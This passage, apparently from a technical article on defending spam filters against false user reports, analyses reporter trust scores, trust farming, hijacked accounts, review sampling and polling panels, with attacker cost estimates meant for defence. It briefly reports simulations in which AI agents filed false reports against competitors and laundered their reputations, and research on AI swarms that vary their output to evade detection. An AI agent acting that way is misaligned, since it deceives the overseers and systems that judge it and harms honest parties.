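The operator can instead compare an account with its own past behavior, an approach that *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) considers for social media. For email, the signal might be that an account suddenly starts moving advertisements out of the spam folder. One person may do this for innocent reasons, but hundreds of people rarely start in the same week and with the same campaigns.

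Suppose 2 percent of honest users show such a change in a given week, and the rate is the same whether or not the clustering flags them. Requiring both signals would then cut the number of honest accounts flagged in the earlier example from 168,300 to about 3,400. A new fake account has no history to compare against, so an operator who applied this test to every account would miss the new fake ones.

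### Honest crowds

Honest reports can look coordinated. When an obvious phishing message reaches a million people at once, thousands may report it within an hour. Their reports share a target and a time, and those from the same office also share an IP address. Cao and colleagues found some IP addresses that more than 100,000 Facebook users shared in a single day.

A single shared event is therefore poor evidence. Repeated shared events are better evidence, provided the operator compares their number with what chance would produce. If two people receive the same 20 campaigns and each reports a random 2 percent of them, they will almost never report the same one. Chance is not a plausible explanation for two accounts that both report 15 of the 20.

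Accounts can also have similar reports because their users are diligent. If two people each independently report 90 percent of the spam they receive, they will both report about 81 percent of the campaigns they have in common. If they also check their mail at similar times, their similarity will be about 0.82, well above the threshold in the earlier example. Such people are among a provider's most useful reporters. The operator can protect them by acting only on groups whose reports conflict with other evidence, such as groups that report mail as not spam when trap accounts also received it.

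Honest users also coordinate their reports. A company whose payslips have landed in the spam folder may ask 300 employees to press "not spam" that morning, and they will do it from the same network. Clustering can't show whether such reports are honest, so someone has to check the emails themselves.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on "active-benign" users, who post as often as bots but aren't coordinated. According to the paper, standard tests give inflated results because they pick users at random. For a spam filter, the test set should include the diligent reporters and the 300 employees. The paper also recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, since a detector can fail as attackers change their behaviour.

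### AI-run accounts

Grouping depends on accounts behaving alike, and AI gives attackers an easy way to make them behave differently. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep separate identities, vary what they write and adapt to the platform's reactions. It warns that they could evade detection based on suspicious similarity. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components already exist in early forms, but that wide use of fully autonomous swarms is unproven.

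In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how such variation affects detectors. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels and added propaganda campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or close timing failed once the campaign messages were reworded, staggered or sent without links. Comparing the meaning of messages exposed loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and its false alarm rate differed between channels with different political views.

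The result on timing counts against relying on one-hour windows. The other results apply less well to spam reports, because a propagandist can make the same point in many different ways, whereas false not-spam reports have to be about the attacker's own mail. An attacker could have each account vote on a different version of the mail, but the versions would still need links or senders in common to benefit from each other's votes.

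The way an account clicks may also reveal that it is automated. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from each other. The paper's classifier detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, detected only one. Browser details were less useful because several agents shared them.

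A webmail provider could record the same movements around the spam button, but not for people who report through a separate mail program. It also couldn't treat every agent as an attacker, because honest people may let an AI assistant sort their mail. Thousands of copies of one assistant might report the same newsletter within seconds of each other, which would look like an attack to SynchroTrap.

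## Weighting reports by the reporter's record

Finding a coordinated group takes time, and the group's reports count in full until then. A provider can limit the early damage by weighting each report by the reporter's record. New accounts then start with no influence, so attackers have to earn it before their false reports have any effect.

Zheleva and colleagues published the most complete description of such a system. The system scores each campaign signature by adding up the trust scores of the trusted users who reported it as spam.

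### How users gain and lose trust

New users start with a trust score of 0, and the maximum is 1. A user's reports count only if the user's trust score is above a threshold, θ_trust. The filter treats a signature as spam once the signature's score is above a second threshold, θ_spam.

When a signature crosses θ_spam, the system rewards some of the users who reported it first:

new trust = old trust + α · (1 − old trust).

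When a user reports a message as not spam, but the system has already classified its signature as spam, the user loses trust:

new trust = old trust − β · old trust.

Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. A reward closes a fraction α of the gap between the user's score and 1, so with α = 0.1 the first reward raises a new user's score from 0 to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. A penalty removes a fraction β of the score, so with β = 0.9 one mistake lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.09. Users can earn at most one reward per period, such as a day, but every wrong not-spam report lowers their score.

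The system needs some trusted reporters at the start to confirm other people's reports. For their test, Zheleva and colleagues chose people with clean histories who had promptly reported the largest spam campaign of one day, and gave them a score of 1. A provider without such histories could start with its own staff.

The test rewarded only the first person to report each new spam message. On a live service, spammers could exploit this rule by reporting their own spam as soon as they send it. The researchers therefore suggest rewarding a random selection of the early reporters.

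### How many days and accounts an attack needs

Each reward multiplies the gap between a user's trust and 1 by (1 − α). A new account that has earned n rewards therefore has a trust score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting this equal to θ_trust or more and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1 − θ_trust) ÷ ln(1 − α).

With one reward a day, n is also the smallest number of days. If an attacker has m accounts, each with a score of θ_trust, their reports give a signature a score of m · θ_trust. To reach θ_spam, the attacker needs

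m ≥ θ_spam ÷ θ_trust.

Zheleva and colleagues set both α and θ_trust to 0.3 in their test on real data, which gives n = 1. Read strictly, their algorithm takes two days, because a score must exceed the threshold and one reward gives exactly 0.3. They set θ_spam to 0.2 percent of the number of trusted users. With 34,803 trusted users, θ_spam is 69.6 and m is 233.

| α | θ_trust | Fewest rewarded days | Fewest accounts at the threshold |
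|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 233 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 233 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 7 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 22 | 78 |

Raising θ_trust makes the attacker wait longer but reduces the number of accounts needed, because each trusted account counts for more. A patient attacker gets the same benefit under the loose settings, where 70 accounts would be enough once each had received 15 rewards.

A percentage is a poor choice for θ_spam when there are few trusted users. One group in the test grew to only 2,558 people, which would put θ_spam at 5.1 and let an attacker reach it with 18 accounts. An operator should also set a fixed minimum for θ_spam.

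An operator can use the formulas in reverse to choose the settings. Making new accounts wait at least 60 rewarded days, with θ_trust at 0.9, requires an α of about 0.038. But honest users would need just as many rewarded days, and most of them report rarely. When Zheleva and colleagues followed 2,715 reliable users for a month, few reported on most days.

### What the trusted users caught

The real data covered 30 days of reports about spam that had already got past a large provider's filter. Zheleva and colleagues picked groups of trusted users on 20 different days, let the system add to each group, and combined the resulting groups. The combined group had 34,803 people, who held less than 1 percent of the provider's accounts. Over the next ten days, 43.8 percent of the signatures that an expert had labelled as spam received at least one report from this group.

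The trusted users also reported spam faster, sending 92 percent of their reports within a day of receiving it, compared with 83.5 percent for other users. For about a third of the signatures, their average report came at least a day earlier than everyone else's.

The 43.8 percent coverage applies only if one trusted report is enough to block a campaign. Coverage fell sharply when the system required more than one report, because few people report any given campaign. An operator therefore can't have both 43.8 percent coverage and the protection of an attacker needing 233 accounts. At the setting that catches the most spam, an attacker with a single trusted account could block a newsletter.

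The researchers ran this test on stored reports, so nobody had a reason to earn trust in order to abuse it later, and the system rarely had to penalise anyone. They also lacked reliable labels for legitimate mail, so they could not measure how much of it the system would have blocked.

### How many attackers become trusted

To study attackers, Zheleva and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, of whom 150 were malicious and sent half of all reports. The malicious users sent correct spam reports 30 percent of the time and false not-spam reports 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 and 20 percent for honest users. The table below shows the results for different values of α and β, with θ_trust at 0.9. Each cell gives the malicious share of the trusted users, followed by the share of honest users who were trusted.

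| α | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% / 99% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 13% / 100% | 5% / 95% | 4% / 93% |
| 0.5 | 14% / 100% | 10% / 97% | 8% / 96% |

Small rewards and large penalties kept the malicious users out, but also excluded about a fifth of the honest ones.

Even the low percentages in this table can be dangerous. If θ_spam is 0.2 percent of the number of trusted users, attackers with scores of 0.9 need to make up only 0.22 percent of the trusted group to block a newsletter. At 2 percent, they would have nine times as many accounts as they need. Only the cells with 0 percent might be safe, and even those could be as high as half a percent before rounding.

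These simulated attackers also gave themselves away in most of their reports. When the researchers made them report correctly more often, more of them became trusted, even with α at 0.1 and β at 0.9. Their share of the trusted group stayed below 20 percent, but a share close to 20 percent means that the system keeps out almost no attackers. If all 150 malicious users and 78 percent of the honest ones were trusted, the malicious share would be 18 percent.

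Zheleva and colleagues considered trusted accounts that suddenly stop reporting spam, which makes the filter less useful. They concluded that the damage stays within reasonable limits unless attackers hold most of the provider's accounts. This conclusion doesn't apply to false spam reports against a newsletter, where a fraction of a percent is enough to cause damage.

### False spam reports go unpunished

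The algorithm lowers a user's trust only when the user reports known spam as "not spam". Users who report a legitimate newsletter as spam lose no trust, and the researchers acknowledged that an account reporting every message as spam might never lose any. They saw little danger in this because spammers want their own mail delivered. To get it delivered, a spammer would have to send false not-spam reports, which lower the account's trust and, in this system, don't reduce a signature's score.

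An attacker who wants to silence a newsletter uses false spam reports, so the lack of a penalty for them is a serious gap. The existing penalty makes it worse, because once trusted attackers have got the newsletter classified as spam, subscribers who correctly report it as not spam lose trust. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, a subscriber with a score just above 0.9 would drop to about 0.09 and need 21 more rewards to become trusted again.

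Zheleva and colleagues suggested limiting how long after a spam verdict users can lose trust for disagreeing with it. They also suggested lowering the trust of users who report messages that the operators consider legitimate. To judge those messages, the operators would need evidence that doesn't come from the same reporters.

### Cloudmark and contested mail

The email security company Cloudmark was already using trust scores commercially. Vipul Ved Prakash released a prototype, Vipul's Razor, as open-source software in 1998 and co-founded the company in 2001. According to Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, the resulting service filtered mail for some 180 million people.

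When a user reports a message, a program on the user's side computes short fingerprints from it to use as campaign signatures. Cloudmark's Trust Evaluation System decides whether to add them to a catalogue of known spam. Prakash and his colleague Adam O'Donnell explain in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (ACM Queue) that several trusted users must support a report before the system accepts it.

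As in the system by Zheleva and colleagues, new users start with zero trust, rewards are small and penalties are harsher. Two differences matter for false reports. Trusted users' not-spam reports count against a fingerprint and can remove it from the catalogue within seconds. Users also lose trust when they report something as spam and the trusted majority disagrees, which closes the gap described above as long as enough trusted users report the newsletter as not spam.

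Soon after the launch, the staff noticed that some fingerprints kept moving in and out of the catalogue. Most belonged to newsletters and mass mailings that some trusted users wanted and others didn't. Cloudmark changed the system to detect this pattern and mark such fingerprints as contested. The filter then ignores the shared verdict and uses other criteria, which can differ from user to user.

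The contested flag is a good defence for a newsletter with active supporters, since an attacker would have to outvote them, but it helps less if readers never look in the spam folder. A spammer with enough trusted accounts might also abuse the flag by reporting a spam campaign as not spam until the system marks the campaign as contested and stops blocking it.

According to Cloudmark, attackers who send false reports most commonly try to unblock a mailing before sending it to the general population. The company argues that they rarely succeed because they must report spam correctly for a long time before even one account is trusted. It says a few trusted accounts can do only "negligible" damage before they lose that trust by disagreeing with the majority, and that attacks become harder as the number of trusted users grows.

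Cloudmark makes these claims about its own product and supports them with reasoning rather than attack counts or test results. The reasoning is sound for an attacker with a few accounts, but it doesn't cover one who prepares several hundred or who targets a message that few trusted users receive.

### Using social ties against fake accounts

Sirivianos, Kim and Yang, in *SocialFilter*, tried to stop attackers from gaining influence by creating more accounts. Their reporters are the administrators of mail servers, who belong to an online social network and report the IP addresses of spamming machines. Each reporter's weight is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

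- Reporter trust starts from a set of administrators whom the system fully trusts and spreads through their friends. If a trusted administrator gives a friend 0.9, and that friend gives someone else 0.8, the third person gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The system adjusts the values between friends according to how well their reports match.
- Identity uniqueness estimates whether an account belongs to a separate real person. An attacker can connect fake accounts to each other without limit, but can persuade only a few real people to befriend them. Clusters with few links to everyone else therefore get low values.

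The system then calculates how strongly it should suspect a machine:

suspicion = (weighted average of the reporters' confidence) ÷ (1 + e^(5 − 5S)),

where S is the sum of the reporters' weights. When S is 2, the divisor is close to 1 and the average counts almost in full. When S is 1, the suspicion is half the average. If a hundred fake accounts have a weight of 0.002 each, S is 0.2, so even if they are all completely confident, the suspicion is only 1.8 percent.

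Sirivianos and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 users from a sample of Facebook's network. In one experiment, 250 of them were spammers with up to 200 fake accounts each, for a total of up to 50,000, as many as the users in the sample. The spammers vouched for one another and reported honest senders as spammers. The system withstood the attack, but when they left out identity uniqueness, the attackers got a lot of spam through and blocked a high percentage of legitimate mail.

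An email provider has no list of friendships, but it could use records of which users regularly email each other. That would be weaker evidence, because the simulation assumed that friends knew each other and could judge each other's competence. People also reply to strangers, so an attacker could use those replies to connect fake accounts to real ones.

### When agreement replaces accuracy

Zheleva and colleagues' system and Cloudmark both reward users for agreeing with people who are already trusted. Cloudmark even defines spam as whatever reaches high confidence. A system that rewards agreement this way can't detect when its trusted users are wrong.

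Community Notes provides evidence of how judging people by their record affects them. In this programme, users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In September 2022 the company made the right to write notes depend on how often a user's ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after the change, using a statistical model that places raters on a scale of viewpoints. It found that the share on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent.

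Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes than other posts. The researchers concluded that people had begun to rate strategically. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the new rule may not explain the whole change.

Email users don't see their trust scores and have no reason to change their reports to suit the scores. But the same rule can distort the choice of trusted users. If the first trusted users report every shop's newsletter as spam, the system raises the scores of others who do the same and lowers the scores of those who mark the newsletters as not spam. After some months, the trusted group could treat all marketing mail as spam, even though many users want some of it.

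Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by how predictable they are. Their method first predicts each rating from the person's general leniency, the note's general quality and the match between their viewpoints. It then weights each person by one divided by the variance of their prediction error, so someone with an error variance of 0.01 counts four times as much as someone with 0.04. A person who always disagrees with the majority in the same way keeps their influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the platform's own method. However, an account that reports every issue of one newsletter is also very predictable, so the method would need testing against attackers before being used for spam reports.

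### Scoring reporters against checked answers

A provider can avoid circular agreement by scoring users on messages whose correct label it knows from another source. Facebook did this for reports of false news. In 2018 the company confirmed that it was predicting users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one, according to South China Morning Post's *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*. Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible, said that people often reported stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a publisher.

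In an example quoted by Boing Boing, Lyons said that if a user reported an article as false and a fact-checker confirmed that it was false, Facebook might give that user's later reports more weight than those of someone who reported articles indiscriminately. The score was one signal among thousands, and Lyons said that no user had a single overall reputation.

Morris (2018) reported in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* that Lyons would not explain all the criteria, which worried some privacy experts. Publishing the criteria would have helped people game the score. The reports don't show how well the score worked.

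*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes Detective, an algorithm that sends a few news items to an expert each day and uses the verdicts to estimate what share of false items and what share of true items each user flags.

The same calculation works for spam reports. If a user reports 90 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail, a report from that user multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 0.9/0.1, or nine. If a user reports both at the same rate, the report leaves the odds unchanged. If a user reports 10 percent of spam and 90 percent of legitimate mail, the report divides the odds by nine. The filter can therefore use reports from a consistent liar, whereas a system with a minimum trust score of zero could only ignore them.

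Detective also treats a recipient's silence as evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose recipients judge only one message in a hundred, with the same 90 percent accuracy. They then report 0.9 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate mail, so each silent recipient multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 0.991/0.999, or about 0.992. One silent recipient barely changes the odds, but 10,000 of them outweigh 36 spam reports. A provider using this calculation would have to exclude recipients who never open their mail, since their silence carries no information.

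In a simulation with 4,039 users, Detective remained effective even when most of them were adversaries. But those adversaries gave wrong answers at a constant rate from the beginning, so the algorithm could learn to discount or reverse their reports. Accounts that behaved well until the attack would fool it much more easily. The calculation also assumes that people report independently. Ten reports from accounts with good records would each multiply the odds by nine, for a combined factor of about 3.5 billion, even if one person controlled all ten accounts. A provider should count a group of linked accounts as a single reporter.

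Tschiatschek and colleagues also proved that the operator has to check some messages just to learn about the reporters. Suppose one user is slightly better than chance and another is either always right or always wrong. An operator who always follows the best current estimate can rely on the first user forever and never learn which kind the second is. Detective avoids this by drawing each user's accuracy at random from the range the evidence allows, so little-known users sometimes influence which items the expert sees.

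Expert checks are expensive, and Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, showed how much an operator can learn about raters' accuracy without them. If two people rate the same messages and are right with probabilities p and q, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree should be (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With enough raters, the operator can use these differences to estimate each person's accuracy.

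Patterns of agreement alone can't show who is right, since a crowd that is right 90 percent of the time produces the same agreement as one that is wrong 90 percent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues proved that knowing one person who is right more than half the time is enough to tell the two apart. The method assumes that each item has a single correct label, so it doesn't suit newsletters. It can also withstand only a small proportion of fake accounts.

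Trust scores can also bias the people who check the reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) compared pairs of software flaw reports, submitted for rewards, that had similar content but different outcomes. In 59.85 percent of the pairs, the more successful report came from the person with the higher reputation. The difference could have other causes, but an email provider can easily avoid the risk by hiding trust scores from staff who label messages.

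### Earning trust in order to spend it

Trust farming means behaving honestly until an account is trusted and then using it for false reports. It takes patience but little work. With α at 0.1 and θ_trust at 0.9, an attacker needs 78 accounts with 22 rewards each, or 1,716 rewards in total. If only one correct report in ten earns a reward, the attacker must submit about 17,000 correct reports. At five seconds each, that takes about 24 hours of clicking, spread over at least 22 days. Attackers can also hire people for such work. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues studied more than seven years of data from Freelancer.com and found that creating accounts was one of the largest categories of work for abusing web services.

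An attacker who wants to keep using the same accounts can mix false reports with honest ones. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, call this reputation laundering. In their simulations, AI agents competed for customers or fish and could report each other for breaking the rules. Some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The researchers first scored each reporter as

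reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of reports that a checker found valid and f is the number it found false. A new agent starts at 2/3, and one that files two valid reports for every false one stays at 2/3 forever. Multiplying f by 3 lowers the score, but it still levels off. The researchers therefore made each further false report cost more than the one before, so that the first counts as 3, the next as 6, and so on.

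| Valid and false reports | Equal weight | False reports count three times | Rising penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 100 and 50 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared five methods in 12 settings, and the method with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of them. A harsher method, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, did best in several settings but also had the worst single result, partly because honest agents sometimes made mistakes. Each simulation lasted only 15 rounds, so the study didn't test the methods against an attacker who prepares for months.

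Over time, rising penalties also punish honest people. Someone with 1,000 valid reports and 10 mistakes has a reputation of 0.86. If they continue at the same error rate until they have 10,000 valid reports and 100 mistakes, their reputation falls to 0.40, well below a newcomer's. An email provider that used this formula would have to let old mistakes expire.

The formula is also too lenient towards accounts that an attacker uses only once. After 100 valid reports, the first false one lowers the reputation from 0.99 to 0.96. The system by Zheleva and colleagues is harsher, since a β of 0.9 cuts the trust score to a tenth. But that penalty applies only to false not-spam reports, so using an account once to falsely report a newsletter as spam would not lower its score.

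*MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighting AI agents that debate a question, compares each agent's recent accuracy with its long-term record. If recent accuracy is half the long-term figure, this part of the formula cuts the agent's weight to a quarter. Applied to spam reports, the method would make it harder for an account to exploit an old good record, but it would lower the account's weight only after the first false reports. To stop the first attack by farmed accounts, the provider has to notice that they suddenly report the same thing, or limit how much any set of reports can change the filter before someone checks them.

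### Hijacked accounts

An attacker who takes over a trusted user's account gets its trust score without having to build it up. In a system like SocialFilter, the attacker also gets the user's real social ties. The user may even keep the score high by continuing to report spam correctly.

Hijacking is a constant problem for large services. In *Who are you?* (2016), Jain, Freeman and colleagues, from LinkedIn and two universities, observed that accounts "get attacked all the time" and pointed to people who reuse passwords. They worked on a statistical measure of whether a user is authentic.

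A provider could use such an estimate to weight each report, multiplying the account's trust score by the probability that its owner is using it. If a report comes from an unfamiliar device on an account with a score of 0.95, and the provider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the owner sent it, the report would count as 0.19. A report from the owner's usual computer would still count almost in full. This wouldn't help against malicious browser extensions like those that Facebook's staff found, because such extensions act during the owner's sessions.

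## Checking reports before they become labels

Operators can use trust scores and clustering to assess the account behind a report, but a hijacked account with a good record can pass both checks. They can also check whether the report itself is true. If a reviewer opens a message reported as "not spam" and finds an advertisement for counterfeit watches, the report is false no matter which account submitted it.

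False spam reports are harder to check this way. A reviewer who reads a charity's newsletter can't tell from its text whether the person who reported it had signed up. The provider has to ask other recipients whether they want it.

No provider can check every report. At 30 seconds each, checking the 1.5 million daily spam reports in the sample that Zheleva and colleagues studied would take more than 1,500 people. But those reports covered only about 6,800 campaign signatures, so seven people could check one message per signature in a working day. Reviewers would have to check a campaign again if later copies linked to a different site.

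### Which reports to review

Four kinds of report deserve a reviewer's time:

- Reports with a large effect. The operator can estimate how many later messages would change folders if the filter accepted the label, and start with the highest numbers.
- Sudden reversals, such as 300 not-spam reports in one morning for a campaign that users had been reporting as spam all week.
- Campaigns on which trusted users and new accounts disagree.
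- Reports that strongly contradict the filter. Nearly every report contradicts it a little, since users report its mistakes, so only messages that scored far from the threshold belong in the queue.

Microsoft's *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a patent on collecting labels from users, suggests instead prioritising common messages and those the filter rates as about 50 percent likely to be spam, because their labels improve the filter most. This is a good way to improve a filter, but it would miss false not-spam reports on obvious spam.

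An attacker who guesses the rules can avoid triggering them, for example by adding a few false reports a day to many campaigns. Attackers can also fill the queue with obvious fakes to keep reviewers busy. The operator should reserve part of the reviewers' time for reports chosen at random, which no attacker can predict. Only the random sample shows how common false reports are overall, because the rate among suspicious reports, say 300 in 1,000, is little help in estimating the rate among the rest.

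### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of a large batch is false, the chance that n random checks miss every false report is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5 percent and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048, so 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The general rule is

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Share of false reports | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
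|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the batch hardly matters. Fifty-nine checks work as well for a million reports as for ten thousand.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge 5 percent of reports, in either direction. In a batch with no false reports, 59 checks would then turn up about three apparent ones. The chance of finding at least one would again be 95 percent, so finding one would not show that the batch contained any.

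The operator can solve most of this problem with little extra work by having a second reviewer independently check the flagged reports. If a report counts as false only when both reviewers say it is, the chance of a false alarm in a clean batch falls to about 14 percent, and the chance of catching a batch with 5 percent false reports stays at about 94 percent.

Random checks across a whole service will probably miss a small attack. If an attacker hides 130 false reports among 1.5 million in a day, the operator would need to check nearly 35,000 reports to have a good chance of finding one. If the false reports are all not-spam reports, and the service receives 30,000 of those that day, sampling only from them reduces the number of checks to 690. The operator should therefore sample not-spam reports separately, along with reports about senders that are close to a complaint limit.

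### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need to see enough of the message to recognise a fake. *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a website where members of the public sorted 92,189 emails. The site showed a picture of each email in Outlook, along with the raw text and technical headers. Visitors could choose "spam", "ham" or "I'm not sure". Without the third option, reviewers would have to guess about contested mail.

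Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave professional security analysts more information: screenshots with the main link marked, pictures of the pages the links opened, and attachments with the dangerous parts removed. The analysts were told not to visit the links themselves, which is a sensible rule for any reviewer.

Reviewers should not see anything an attacker could have produced to influence them, including the number of reports, the proposed label and the sender's complaint rate. In the Hotmail case, Microsoft alleged that its staff unblocked spam because of "not spam" figures the spammers had manufactured. As with trust scores, the operator should also hide each reviewer's answer from the other, because a second opinion is only useful if it is independent.

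Privacy limits what reviewers may read. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) observe in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that reviewers can usually view messages only under restrictive and awkward conditions. The public could read the SpamOrHam emails only because the legitimate ones had become public in the Enron investigation and the spam came from a public archive. An operator can reduce the intrusion by limiting review to mass mailings and removing the recipient's name and address. Leaving out private messages does little to weaken the review, since attackers can rarely report them.

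### How often reviewers are wrong

Cormack and Kołcz cite studies in which people misclassified 3 to 7 percent of the email they sorted. They also compared two independent sets of SpamOrHam votes on 80,476 messages and found disagreement on 10 percent. If each voter errs at random with probability e, two voters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 10 percent disagreement implies an error rate of about 5 percent.

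Some of the mistakes would have helped an attacker. Graham-Cumming reports that many voters took a phishing message imitating PayPal for a real one, and that several classified genuine marketing mail from US Airways as spam. But voters also corrected an expert mistake by recognising that a message to an alumni mailing list, officially labelled as spam, was legitimate.

These voters were amateurs looking at other people's mail. The 52 analysts who worked without AI in Bono's experiment were professionals. They found 79 percent of the malicious emails, but only 42 percent of the emails they called malicious really were. The scoring partly explains this, because analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and only one for a harmless email, which encouraged them to call an email malicious when they were unsure.

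A good filter can be more accurate than the people checking it, so when a reviewer disagrees with a confident filter, the reviewer may well be wrong. The best filter Cormack and Kołcz tested appeared to have an error rate of 6.8 percent when they graded it against one set of public votes, but only 0.85 percent when they graded it against the combined verdict of several filters. The second figure could be too low, because the filters may share some mistakes.

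The researchers suggest sending human reviewers only the messages on which two sets of labels disagree. The reviewers then only have to be right more often than chance to show which set is better. This saves a lot of reading, but if false reports have already misled all the filters in the same way, their labels will agree and nobody will check the messages they got wrong.

### Panels that attackers can't volunteer for

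A provider can choose which users to ask about messages instead of relying on whoever decides to report them. Hotmail was doing this by 2003 through its Feedback Loop, which Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite describe in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale*. Microsoft selected more than 100,000 users at random. Each day it picked one random message from each user's incoming mail and asked the user to classify it as good or spam.

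*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) reports that by 2007 Microsoft was polling more than 200,000 people a day. It selected messages regardless of whether they were headed for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion, although mail from the worst known sources never entered the process. The polling therefore produced many labels for legitimate mail, which ordinary reports do not. Hulten and colleagues had also noticed informally that people are more likely to report spam the more it offends them, and polling avoided this bias.

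Microsoft calls the pooled answers Sender Reputation Data. Members couldn't volunteer. They needed an active account at least six months old and had to respond to a random invitation, according to ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules*, an undated trade column. Within 24 hours of receiving a message, a panel member gets an exact copy with a note asking whether it is junk, according to Validity's *Help! I'm Suspended for Sender Reputation Data (SRD)*. Senders never learn who voted. Marketers complain that they therefore can't remove unhappy readers from their lists, but the secrecy also stops spammers from finding the panel members on theirs.

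Microsoft says that these classifications help train its SmartScreen filter and are a key input into sender reputation.

#### How well a panel resists an attack

Random selection keeps most of an attacker's accounts off the panel, but not all of them. Suppose a provider has 200 million accounts and a panel of 200,000, and an attacker owns two million accounts that look real. About 2,000 of these would be on the panel. If they receive only the attacker's spam, every question they get will be about that spam, which gives the attacker up to 2,000 false votes a day.

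That is far fewer than two million, but it could outweigh the honest votes on a small campaign. The daily limit is essential. The Microsoft patent warns that without limits a spammer could open an account, send it millions of spam messages and classify them all as good. The patent proposes polling each user on, for example, one message in ten and at most one every two hours. It also suggests restricting the panel to paying customers, which would make each false vote more expensive.

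The patent describes several ways to find unreliable panel members. For example, the provider can send them test messages with known answers, or train a filter on the votes of 90 percent of the users and see how often the rest disagree with it. Such checks would catch careless people, but not an attacker who lies only about their own campaigns.

A standing panel is also too small to protect a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers at the provider. In the same example, about ten of those subscribers would be panel members. If each member receives 20 messages a day and the provider asks about one, the panel produces, on average, one vote for every two issues.

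The provider can instead poll a random sample of the disputed mailing's recipients. If 130 attackers and 20 honest readers report the newsletter, attackers make up 87 percent of the reporters but only 1.3 percent of the 10,000 recipients. A poll of 100 recipients would therefore include one or two attackers. No page from a provider describes a poll aimed at suspected false reports, but Microsoft's panel already had the systems needed to run one.

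A poll works less well on a spammer's trial mailing, which may go almost entirely to accounts the spammer owns. The provider should leave new accounts out of the poll and poll again when the volume rises. The patent includes a similar safeguard. When a feature the filter associates with good mail suddenly appears far more often than usual, the system holds the messages until enough poll results arrive.

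#### When honest recipients disagree

Panel members make mistakes too. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, estimated that "very roughly" 3 percent of the Hotmail labels were errors. Some were obvious, such as a virus or phishing message marked as good. In other cases, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the people who received the same message called it spam, and the researchers often could not tell whether anyone had made a mistake.

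This kind of disagreement is common. Chang and colleagues grouped near-identical messages from two months of panel data into campaigns. Only a third of the campaign messages belonged to campaigns on which all voters agreed. About a quarter belonged to campaigns that between 20 and 80 percent of voters called spam.

The operator should treat such mail as contested instead of forcing a single label on it. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) tested four ways to find it automatically. A detector trained on campaigns with mixed votes was the most precise, while comparing the scores of ten separately trained filters worked best when the aim was to find as much contested mail as possible. A single filter's uncertainty was a poor guide, perhaps because spam that partly evades a filter also gets an uncertain score.

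### Trap addresses

A trap address belongs to nobody, so mail that arrives there is almost certainly spam. Validity distinguishes addresses set up as traps from those recycled from abandoned accounts. The Microsoft patent suggests planting an address on a web page in white text on a white background, so that address-collecting programs will find it without people seeing it.

Traps are especially useful against false not-spam reports, because the spammer doesn't know which addresses to leave out. If a provider has 10,000 traps and a campaign goes to one in every thousand addresses at random, about ten traps will receive it. If that campaign then gets thousands of not-spam reports, they should go straight to a reviewer.

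A trap can't confirm that a message is wanted, and its mail can unbalance the training data. In an example from the patent, the provider polls ten users on a tenth of their mail. Ten traps supply about ten times as much spam as those users do, so the provider has to give the trap messages less weight.

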